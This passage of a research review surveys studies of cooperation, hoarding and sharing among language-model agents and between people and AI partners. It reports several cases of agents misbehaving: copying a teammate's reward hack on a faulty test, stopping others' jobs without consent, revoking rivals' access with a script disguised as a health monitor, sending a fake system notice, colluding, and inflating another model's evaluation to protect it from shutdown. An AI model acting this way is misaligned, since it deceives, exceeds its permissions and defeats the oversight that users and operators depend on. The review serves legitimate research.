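The uniform altruists earned a lot of reward in HarvestPatch, but a few of them collected most of it while the rest worked for their benefit. McKee and colleagues therefore preferred to compare median returns, which a few high earners can't inflate. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. They take the higher medians as a sign that diverse populations produce more general policies.

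The evidence for that is weaker than the medians suggest. No uniform population had a target of 75°, so the mixed populations' success in Cleanup may be due more to a good average target than to variety. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing made little difference to total reward. Among mixed populations with a high average, those with more variety had slightly higher medians in HarvestPatch, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. The agents also never met any agents from outside their population of 30. Changing the group every episode is a harder test than keeping the same five agents together, but an easier one than Melting Pot's.

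### Language models with unfamiliar partners

A network trained on Cleanup can't play another game if the observations and actions are different, but a language model can read the rules of almost any game, which makes wider tests possible. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest with 197 participants, in which 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the code around it, such as memory and planning.

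The agents played five kinds of text-based game. Workers decided whether to join a strike, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, villages negotiated a defence pact, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 hidden ones with different settings and unfamiliar partners, some uncooperative.

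The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline designed to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion.

Several teams told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have been fitted too closely to those scenarios. Gemma 2 is far weaker than current language models, so the average is a poor guide to what they can do. Even so, anyone who develops an agent against a fixed set of partners risks a similar drop between practice and evaluation.

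Training can teach agents to cooperate while guarding against exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions influence its partner's later choices. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents earned close to the payoff for mutual cooperation with copies of themselves and with a partner that always cooperated, and they defected against one that always defected. In a negotiation game, they cooperated with agents trained on summed rewards and avoided exploitation by agents trained selfishly. The result held across eight training runs, though the range of partners was narrow.

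### Training on one dilemma and testing on others

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using rewards based on moral theories. The utilitarian reward was the two players' total payoff. The deontological reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Some of the strategies the model learned carried over to several other two-player, two-choice games.

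*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had learned anything general. This is a serious problem because a model that had only learned to pick the cooperative option every time would also do well by the utilitarian standard in Stag Hunt if its partner hunted too. Games in which the usual cooperative move does harm would be a better test.

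A model's behaviour before training also affects whether later cooperation can be credited to learned habits. After Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma alone, the copy with moral training invested in 99% of trust games, returned its partner's trust in 88%, and proposed equal splits in the ultimatum game. But GPT-4o was already highly cooperative, so much of this behaviour may have predated the fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues aimed only to show that a small training set could produce recognisably different agents, not that either agent would behave the same way everywhere.

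*Pedagogical Games* tested transfer between much less similar tasks. The researchers fine-tuned language models on games described only in numbers, then placed them in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. The games' difficulty also had to match the model's ability. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not carry over, possibly because a model can succeed with a single partner by copying that partner's last move, whereas a group game requires some attention to the common result.

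Practice on several games can also make agents do worse in a later one. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, took agents through a series of increasingly complex games before a public goods game in which players could punish one another. This lowered the agents' payoffs by 27.4%, possibly because they had learned to expect defection in the earlier games. In a separate test, letting four players send each other a single word raised cooperation in Stag Hunt from 0% to 48.3%, so a simple way to communicate may sometimes help more than further training.

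An agent's owner may not want it to have a sharing habit, even one that carries over perfectly. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that moral training can make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit. Tewolde and colleagues add that prosocial training helps only if users and model providers choose to deploy it, and that it may not survive real incentives and growing capabilities. They prefer arrangements such as contracts, which also work for selfish agents.

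### From AI partners to people

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks prepare soup and both receive the same reward for each soup they serve, so the game tests teamwork rather than willingness to share. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) paired 36 people with four agents, each trained by a different method to work with unfamiliar partners. All four agents had practised with a varied population of simulated cooks.

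The study used two kitchens. In one, neither cook can reach everything, so they have to pass ingredients across a counter. In the other, either cook can make soup alone, but passing onions across the counter is faster. The table shows rewards in the second kitchen and how often the agents ignored a person's attempt to pass them something.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a simulated person | With real people | Attempts ignored |
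|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 100 | 76 | 70% |
| MEP | 100 | 140 | 50 | 82% |
| HSP | 120 | 160 | 41 | 81% |
| FCP | 60 | 100 | 23 | 98% |

All four scored lower with real people than with copies of themselves. Networks trained to imitate human players were not a reliable substitute for real people either. HSP scored highest with these networks but third with real people. Some of the shortfall may be due to the players' inexperience, since nearly two-thirds had never played Overcooked.

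The researchers also counted useful handovers, which they call constructive interdependence. In a useful handover, one cook's action makes the other's possible and the ingredient ends up in a finished dish. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, teams of a person and an agent averaged between 0.9 and 1.9 useful handovers, even though some of them scored well. COLE's best team earned a reward of 120 with only 3.8 useful handovers. The correlation between reward and useful handovers was 0.19 in this kitchen and 0.81 in the one where cooks had to cooperate. A good score is therefore weak evidence of teamwork if one cook can do the job alone.

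The measure counts any onion left on the counter as an attempt to cooperate, so it may include some that people put down for other reasons. A test with a scripted partner avoided this problem because the partner always placed onions on the counter for the agent to collect. COLE and MEP ignored 89% and 76% of these onions, respectively, while HSP and FCP ignored all of them and earned nothing.

The likely cause is the training reward. An agent that gets the same reward for soup however the team makes it has little reason to learn to make handovers, which help only if the partner does its part. When Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the agents with a bonus for useful handovers, the number of handovers rose and the task reward stayed about the same. These were early results from training, and the retrained agents have not yet been tested with human partners.

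### How habits pass between teammates

A language model can also pick up a habit from its teammates without any change to its weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test. The experiments concern cheating rather than sharing, but they measure how far a habit spreads once an agent has seen a teammate's example.

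In one experiment, some agents saw a record of a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", while others saw an empty record. All of them then got a new problem with an empty record. On this problem, 70% of the first group cheated, compared with 32% of the second. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not carry over to the new agent.

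Learned habits carried over between tasks even less in a larger experiment. Vaid connected 256 agents in a network and planted one cheater. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. No submission in these networks had an "accepted" label, which may partly explain the difference.

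Agents may have copied the cheat because the label looked like permission, or because the example showed them how to do it. Vaid found signs of both. With an added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore mattered, but most agents still copied. These experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

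Another experiment from the same month, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), found no clear evidence that cheating spread among agents. Cheating had little chance to spread, because only 9 of the 140 teams with a planted cheater had an agent that posted anything. Some agents that read the cheater's message described cheating as "the team norm". If agents treat sharing the same way, a visible example of approved sharing might spread quickly within a team and disappear when a new agent takes over.

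### What favours carry-over

Training with varied partners probably helps sharing habits carry over, provided some of those partners defect. The Overcooked agents had varied partners but could earn a reward while ignoring all of them, so the task also has to make the agent's reward depend on what its partner does. Conditional cooperation seems to carry over better than unconditional generosity because it still works when the new partner is selfish. The clearest evidence that habits carry over to new games comes from group dilemmas of suitable difficulty. When an agent picks up habits from teammates, keeping the conversation in which it saw them helps those habits carry over.

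A convincing test of a sharing habit would compare the trained agent with the same model before training, using partners and games not used during development. It would also include a game in which the familiar cooperative move is wrong. Few studies come close to this, and none of those described here tested the same trained agent with both new games and people.

It is also unknown whether an agent trained to share points would share money or computing time that its own task needs, or whether the habit would survive further training for another purpose. In *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), the Centre for Human Progress plans to study which norms and institutions help populations of language model agents cooperate, using larger and more lifelike simulations than most earlier work. The project has not yet reported results.

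## When do language model agents free-ride, hoard or share?

A language model agent may need the same budget, calendar or codebase as other agents, even if nobody has trained it to share. Suppose four researchers each have an agent running jobs overnight on one computing budget, and by morning one agent's minor jobs have used up almost all of it. The agent may have put its own result first, knowing how this would affect the others. It may have been willing to hold back but had no way to agree with the others on whose jobs mattered most. It may not have realised that the others depended on the same budget. Or it may have understood the situation and served the researcher who launched it, as assistants are supposed to do.

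Free-riding and hoarding can have different causes, and each needs a different remedy. Payments or contracts might restrain a selfish agent, but a group without a plan needs someone to make one, and a confused agent needs clearer instructions. Loyalty to a user may not be a fault, unless the users would have preferred a compromise.

### Public goods games

The public goods game is the simplest test of free-riding. Each player gets some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. If each of N players starts with e tokens and player i contributes cᵢ, that player's payoff is

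πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

Because the multiplier α is larger than 1 but smaller than N, each contributed token adds more than one token to the group's total but returns less than one to the player who gave it. Each player therefore earns most by giving nothing.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two pools, one with sanctions and one without. Contributions to a pool were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members, so in a pool of seven, a contributed token returned only 0.23 to its giver. Members of the pool with sanctions had another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another after seeing the contributions. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and a token spent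 on a punishment took 3 from the recipient. An agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed. Punishment creates its own dilemma, because the whole group benefits when a free-rider starts contributing, but only the punisher spends tokens to make that happen.

The agents could not talk, and the researchers relabeled them every round, so no agent could build a reputation. The prompts gave the rules and recent results but did not suggest a goal. The table compares four conventional models with reasoning models and with people in the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that inspired the design. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Free-riders are agents that gave 5 tokens or fewer.

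| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free-riders | Chose the pool with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 93% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
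| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

Every conventional model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also sorted the models by how they behaved over time. Some cooperated throughout, some swung between cooperating and withdrawing, some gradually gave less, and some followed a fixed strategy whatever the others did. To enforce cooperation, people punished about five times for every three rewards. Among the conventional models, GPT-4o never punished, and Llama and DeepSeek rewarded about twenty times for each punishment.

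The title presents reasoning as the cause, but the o3-mini results do not fit that explanation neatly, because the model contributed more as it reasoned more. At the highest reasoning setting, two-thirds of its agents gave at least 15 tokens and nearly a third gave 5 or fewer. The agents earned 37 tokens per round, less than if everyone had free-ridden, probably because each punishment destroys four tokens. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, so other differences in training could explain part of the gap.

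Results for newer models are mixed. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested mostly defected without contracts or similar arrangements, whereas Claude Fable 5 usually helped its partner in Malenfant's scripted experiment, even when doing so left it worse off.

Low contributions in a public goods game are fairly good evidence of a selfish choice. The prompt states the rules, and giving nothing earns the most whatever the others do, so there is little to coordinate. The models' explanations support this reading. Models in groups that failed tended to reason about maximising their own payoff, while those in successful groups tended to reason about the common good. But these agents served no user and had no stated goal, so each model had to guess what the tokens were for.

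### Running down a common stock

Taking from a shared stock is harder than giving to a pool, because an agent has to judge how much it can take without depleting the stock. GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, gave groups of language models a renewable resource to manage. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) reports that most models failed to sustain it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that the smaller models used up the resource despite good intentions, which suggests poor judgement more than greed.

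Models also differ in how they treat rivals when supplies run short. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which agents could attack one another or share. Claude models mostly shared, while GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the Gemini 2.5 models in 50%.

Agents can strip a shared resource even when they all have the same goal. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in the video game Minecraft with the instruction to "build a thriving civilization". Within 90 seconds they had cut down almost every tree near their starting point, each going for the nearest wood before the group had a plan. The agent listed first in the directory then became the leader and wrote a plan for the others to replant saplings and look for wood farther away. When food ran short, another agent kept a ledger and approved requests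 for single pieces of cooked fish. This was a single run, so it shows only that agents can move from unrestricted use to rationing without outside help.

### One agent for everyone or one each

At work, agents usually serve someone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user has their own agent. They used 77 scenarios in four environments:

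- **Computing budget:** 4 to 16 researchers run jobs overnight on one token budget. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million.
- **Merge queue:** four programmers each want a fix in the next release, but the shared testing machines can't process them all in time.
- **Clinic:** urgent patients need same-day appointments on a full calendar, so somebody has to move a routine patient and rebook them.
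- **Group orders:** friends order food or book a trip together, and one of them makes a particular request, such as having only a side dish.

The single agent did better in all four. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the agents in the teams could message each other.

| Environment and measure | One agent for everyone (Opus, Sonnet) | One agent each (Opus, Sonnet) |
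|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Merge queue: value of merged fixes, compared with the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and routine patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

In the group orders, a single agent honoured the particular request about twice as often as a team did.

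Messaging made a large difference in the computing budget task. Without it, teams achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic task, however, silent teams did at least as well as talking ones for four of the five models tested. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and talking teams 69.5%. The clinic agents could all read the same patient notes, so they could share information without sending messages.

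Hoarding caused little of the loss. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that never submits a job gains nothing for itself or its user. Much of the remaining loss was associated with tokens spent on work the agents never finished.

Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this seemingly selfish interference usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without it, though users whose jobs were stopped would still have reason to complain.

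### What fixed the teams

The remedies give some of the best evidence about causes. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in another it could only give advice. Both versions did better than a team with no lead at every group size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, both versions beat the single agent in groups of four and eight. The advice worked even though the other agents could ignore it, so they had probably lacked a plan more than a willingness to compromise.

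Teams had the same problem in the merge queue, where they merged the more valuable of two fixes first in only 19% to 49% of cases. A single agent did so almost every time. When the agents knew the release manager's priorities and a lead told them which fix to drop, they achieved 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead, as long as they knew the priorities.

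In the clinic, the agents were too reluctant to move existing appointments. When Opus 5 failed to book an urgent patient in time, it usually offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. Each agent was acting for the urgent patient, so neither selfishness nor excessive loyalty explains these failures. Missing information was only part of the problem. In the scenarios where facts arrived over several calls, one of the agents eventually had all the facts it needed for 80% of the patients that Opus 5 failed to book in time.

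The most effective instructions were to insist on a same-day booking, to act on information from relatives and other callers, and to book before ending the call. With them, success rose to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both rates beat the single agent's, but the single agent had not received the new instructions.

Group orders often failed because an agent paid before reading its messages. The request had reached the paying agent's inbox in at least 94% of completed orders, but the agent had read it in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the failed orders succeeded when rerun this way, compared with 46% when rerun without the block. Letting only a lead pay barely helped, since the lead could also pay too early.

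Agents that had read the request honoured it only 56% to 68% of the time. In most runs, at least one agent changed the order in a way that went against the request. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unsupported claim about somebody. The experiment does not establish whether these actions caused the failures.

### Teams with a common goal

Teams of agents can still fail when they all work towards one goal and have no separate users to be loyal to. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 3 to 20 agents long joint tasks in an online role-playing game. The best of four mostly small models completed 52.0% of the tasks. Failures came from breakdowns in communication, confusion about roles, and plans the agents lost track of.

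In one experiment covered in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one or a few agents had the facts that pointed to the right one. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, report that most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the facts almost always did. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85%.

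Groups did better when the work was easy to divide. In another of the experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for software flaws and found 266, while a set of agents working separately found 21. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese account of the study, explains that this gap overstates the benefit of working together, because the connected agents used about four times as many tokens and roughly half of their finds came from code that the others had not been asked to search. In the code that both searched, the cost per flaw was about the same. When tasks depended on one another, some groups avoided conflict only by dividing the work so completely that they hardly collaborated.

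A team can also neglect something that each member would have looked after if working alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined why. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating just enough sepsis patients to reach 95%, and nobody else, would already have cost about $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

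A team of one manager and eight programmers caught far fewer cases than a single agent running the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 or less with two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behavior alone or in one kind of team is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another kind of team.

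Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had a language model check the transcripts for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm or tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety in the sepsis task, and the difference fell to 4 points after accounting for the three behaviours. The link was much weaker in the news task.

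This resembles free-riding on other members' vigilance, but a programmer that skips the safety check, like a lazy agent in training, gains nothing by it. The agents were also doing what the manager had asked, since it had given each of them only one part of the program.

A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a document listing the safety requirements. The study used only Claude models. Its safety scores also reward caution, so programs with higher scores led to more treatment and higher costs, and were not better in every respect.

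### When instructions conflict

Agents can behave much more aggressively when one agent's success means another's failure. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had instructions to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026) reports that Mythos prepared to revoke its rivals' access. Opus 4.8 wrote a script that kept finding and stopping the others' processes, and disguised it as a system health monitor. According to *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！Anthropic：一个AI安全，一群AI未必* (新智元, 2026), the agents locked one another's accounts over a four-hour run, then agreed a truce, apologised and called in humans to resolve the conflict.

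Each agent could gain only by completing its assignment, so their behavior looks more like excessive loyalty to instructions than self-interest. More capable agents were not necessarily better at resolving the conflict, and they could act faster and more covertly before working out why someone was undoing their changes.

### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter can separate the possible causes by changing one feature of a task at a time:

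| Version of the task | What failure suggests |
|---|---|
| One agent, one user, no competitors | Misunderstanding or lack of skill |
| Several agents, all told to maximise the group's result | Poor coordination, if one agent succeeds alone |
| Several agents, each serving its own user | Loyalty or self-interest, if the group succeeds with a common goal |
| The same, but every user has said they would accept a compromise | Self-interest, if the agents still refuse to compromise |

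None of the studies above ran all four versions of one task. For the computing budget and the merge queue, Paliskara and colleagues ran the version with one user and no competitors, which helps rule out a lack of skill as an explanation. But their main comparison changes two things at once, because the single agent both serves everyone and sees every request in one place. Testing separate agents that were all told to serve the whole group would show how much each difference matters.

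It is also useful to check what an agent knew when it acted, as the unread messages in the group orders show. In games with points, the experimenter can vary the payoffs, as Malenfant did. An agent that stops helping exactly when helping no longer benefits it is probably not confused.

### When agents give things up for each other

Cassel and colleagues studied sharing directly by testing five models in seven settings for "welfare regard", which means considering, for another model's own sake, how an action might benefit or harm it. In one setting, an agent has just enough time on a shared computer to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent arrives and can't start anything unless the first gives up some of its places in the queue.

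Grok 4.3 gave up places most often, followed by GPT-5.5, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most and least generous models differed by 17 percentage points. Claude scored highest overall across the seven settings, at 38% compared with 27% to 32% for the others, but it was more generous with comfort than with resources, while the opposite was true of GPT. A model's kind words to a struggling colleague are therefore weak evidence that it will share computing time.

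Some agents asking for space tried deception. A Gemini agent sent a message disguised as a system notice, claiming that the simulation had ended and telling the other agent to cancel its jobs. Agents that received such messages generally saw through them.

Claude helped less when helping meant giving up more, though the clearest test of this involved its attention rather than a shared resource. Claude was monitoring conversations between agents and could step in when one abused another, but doing so left other conversations unchecked. It always stepped in when fewer than three would go unchecked, and did so less as that number rose towards 200. These results cover only three of the six conversations tested, because the number left unchecked made no difference in the others.

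Claude also favoured agents that it believed to be Claude. In a setting where agents competed for supplies, Cassel and colleagues varied the other agent's model and its label separately. Claude shared with GPT-5.5 in 51% of runs when it was labelled Opus 4.8, but with Opus 4.8 in only 15% when it was labelled GPT-5.5. The actual model made no significant difference. Claude usually said that it shared with a supposed Claude because this was efficient, and that it refused other models because it needed to focus on its own task. Gemini also favoured models from its own family, mostly by comforting and helping them, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse than it treated other models.

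These results don't establish why the models shared. An agent may give up its place because it assumes that both agents work for the same organisation, or because its training has made it helpful to anyone who asks. Whatever the motive, its own user bears the consequences if the jobs miss their deadline, and nobody in the experiment had told the agent that its user would accept this risk.

Agents that favour their own model family can also harm people outside the exchange. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender's agent that offers better terms to customers whose agents run the same model. Sellers' agents that cooperate with each other can also hurt buyers. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately, and 冷眸 reports that agents could also coordinate prices through public signals alone.

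The evaluator METR has documented agents giving up their own chances of completing a task to help their group. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from the sociologist Or Rubin. The agents may have yielded to repeated encouragement from their peers, copied the self-sacrifice described in their training text, or learned from team rewards to put the group first. Cassel and colleagues point out that the agents may also have regarded the whole group as themselves, in which case they were not being altruistic.

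Such loyalty is valuable when the group's aim is good and the agents' users have agreed to it. It is dangerous when the group is doing something its operators would forbid, because loyalty may keep a member that objects from stopping or reporting it. Many safety measures use one model to check another's work, and they fail if the checker sides with the model it is checking. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Potter and co-authors in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluation. No experiment has yet established whether the models that share most readily are also the most likely to cover for each other.

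## How do people treat AI teammates when rewards are at stake?

People often cooperate less with a machine than with another person in the same game. Researchers call this the machine penalty, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as a recurrent finding. But its size varies a lot, and some experiments find no penalty. The results may depend partly on who gets the money that the machine earns.

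### Exploiting a cooperative machine

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found that the penalty does not simply reflect people's expectation that an AI partner will defect. The study compared 604 people in the United States with 600 in Japan. Each person played one game, once, with either a human or an AI agent. The researchers described the AI agent as being developed to reason similarly to humans.

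Some people played the Prisoner's Dilemma and others played a Trust game. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. The second player has no reason to fear betrayal, because the first player has already cooperated.

Karpus and colleagues found that Americans expected an AI agent to be about as cooperative as a person but cooperated with it less. They felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine. In Japan, people cooperated equally with both and felt similarly about exploiting either. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that people in both countries would exploit the AI. The Japanese result dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since.

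Karpus and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might disregard a machine's payoff. They may think that losing points can't hurt a machine. They may also doubt that its cooperation was a sacrifice, since they don't imagine it weighing its own interests against theirs. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, either belief would lower the guilt weight towards machines.

Just knowing that a partner is a machine can make people cooperate less. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and co-authors in which people cooperated more with bots than with other people. The difference disappeared when participants learned that they were playing with a bot.

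### Cooperative, selfish and fair agents

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent's character could remove the penalty without hiding that the agent was a machine. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities and divided them into eight groups of 144. Participants in four groups knew whether their partners were people or "intelligent machines", while those in the other four knew only that a partner might be either.

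Each participant played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner every time. Each player sent two messages to the other before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator 10. Participants earned 0.06 yuan per point.

The agents ran on GPT-4 with identical instructions apart from a short persona:

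- **Cooperative:** maximise both players' payoffs and care about the partner's feelings.
- **Selfish:** maximise your own payoff and ignore the partner's.
- **Fair:** maximise your own payoff but value fairness and the partner's payoff too, while giving your own interests more weight.

The table covers participants who knew what their partners were.

| Partner | People's cooperation, compared with a human partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements people broke | Agreements the agent broke |
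|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 75.5% | 45.2% | – |
| Fair agent | 3.8 points lower | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| Cooperative agent | 16.9 points lower | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | 26.5 points lower | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

The gap for fair agents was not statistically significant, but the other two gaps were. Multiplying the rate of agreements by the share of agreements that people kept gives rough minimum cooperation rates of about 41% with people, 38% with fair agents, 26% with cooperative agents and 17% with selfish ones.

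Wang and colleagues attribute the fair agents' success to reciprocity. Like people, a fair agent is willing to cooperate but may withdraw if it expects betrayal or an unequal result. They argue that this makes cooperation the norm. Participants who played with fair agents gave the highest estimates of how often other participants cooperated. Across the experiment, these estimates were the best predictor of a person's own cooperation.

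### Did the broken promises help?

In the pooled data on agents, people cooperated most when agents occasionally broke their promises. The experiment didn't test whether occasional promise-breaking itself increases cooperation, because the researchers varied the agents' personas, which changed what the agents wrote as well as how often they broke promises. Most of the rise in cooperation at low rates of promise-breaking could be due to the difference between cooperative agents, which never broke an agreement, and fair ones.

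Most participants also had few broken promises to react to. Agreements occurred in 87.5% of rounds and agents broke 9.6% of those agreements, so a participant would see 0.84 broken agreements in ten rounds on average. If the breaches were spread at random, about four in ten participants would have seen none.

Participants cooperated less with cooperative agents than with fair ones, even though they rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy and likable and their messages as clearer. Trust and good communication therefore don't explain the pattern either. Participants also rated cooperative agents as less intelligent, and ratings of intelligence predicted cooperation with agents better than ratings of trustworthiness did. Some people may have taken advantage of a partner that seemed naive.

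If a partner was certain to cooperate, a participant who defected gained only 10 points, or 0.6 yuan, while the partner lost 60. A guilt weight above one-seventh would have been enough to prevent defection. People who defected against cooperative agents acted as if the agent's loss hardly counted, though many also broke agreements with one another.

The explanation based on norms is plausible, but the journal version of the study, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), makes clear that it rests on a correlation. Participants estimated others' cooperation only after playing, so those who had cooperated may have assumed that others did the same.

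Location may also explain the fair agents' success. Among participants who knew their partner's nature, those paired with fair agents were in Xi'an and the other three groups were in Kunming. The penalties for cooperative and selfish agents therefore come from comparisons within Kunming, while the fair agents' success comes from a comparison between the two cities.

Among the groups without labels, those paired with people and those paired with fair agents were both in Xi'an, so comparing them avoids differences between cities. Cooperation was 2.2 points lower with fair agents than with people. In groups from Taiyuan, it was 6.3 points lower with cooperative agents and 12.5 points lower with selfish ones. The gap for cooperative agents is significant in one of the paper's tests, but not in a test that adjusts for multiple comparisons. These results give some support to the claim that fair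 agents can match people, but the claim that only fair agents can do so depends on people knowing that they face a machine.

### Playing with the same AI repeatedly

An agent that almost never breaks its word can do well if its partner has to keep dealing with it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in a laboratory. After each round, there was an 80% chance that the game would continue with the same partner. Most participants played with GPT-5.2 and either didn't chat with it, chatted before the first round, or chatted before every round. Another group played with a human partner and chatted before every round.

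Without chat, participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. The rate was 84% with one chat and 85% with a chat every round. Cooperation with a human partner was about 8 percentage points lower than in the matching AI group, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant and had faded by the last three games. When people could chat every round, 40% followed a strategy of always cooperating with the AI, compared with 15% with a human. People kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half their threats to punish.

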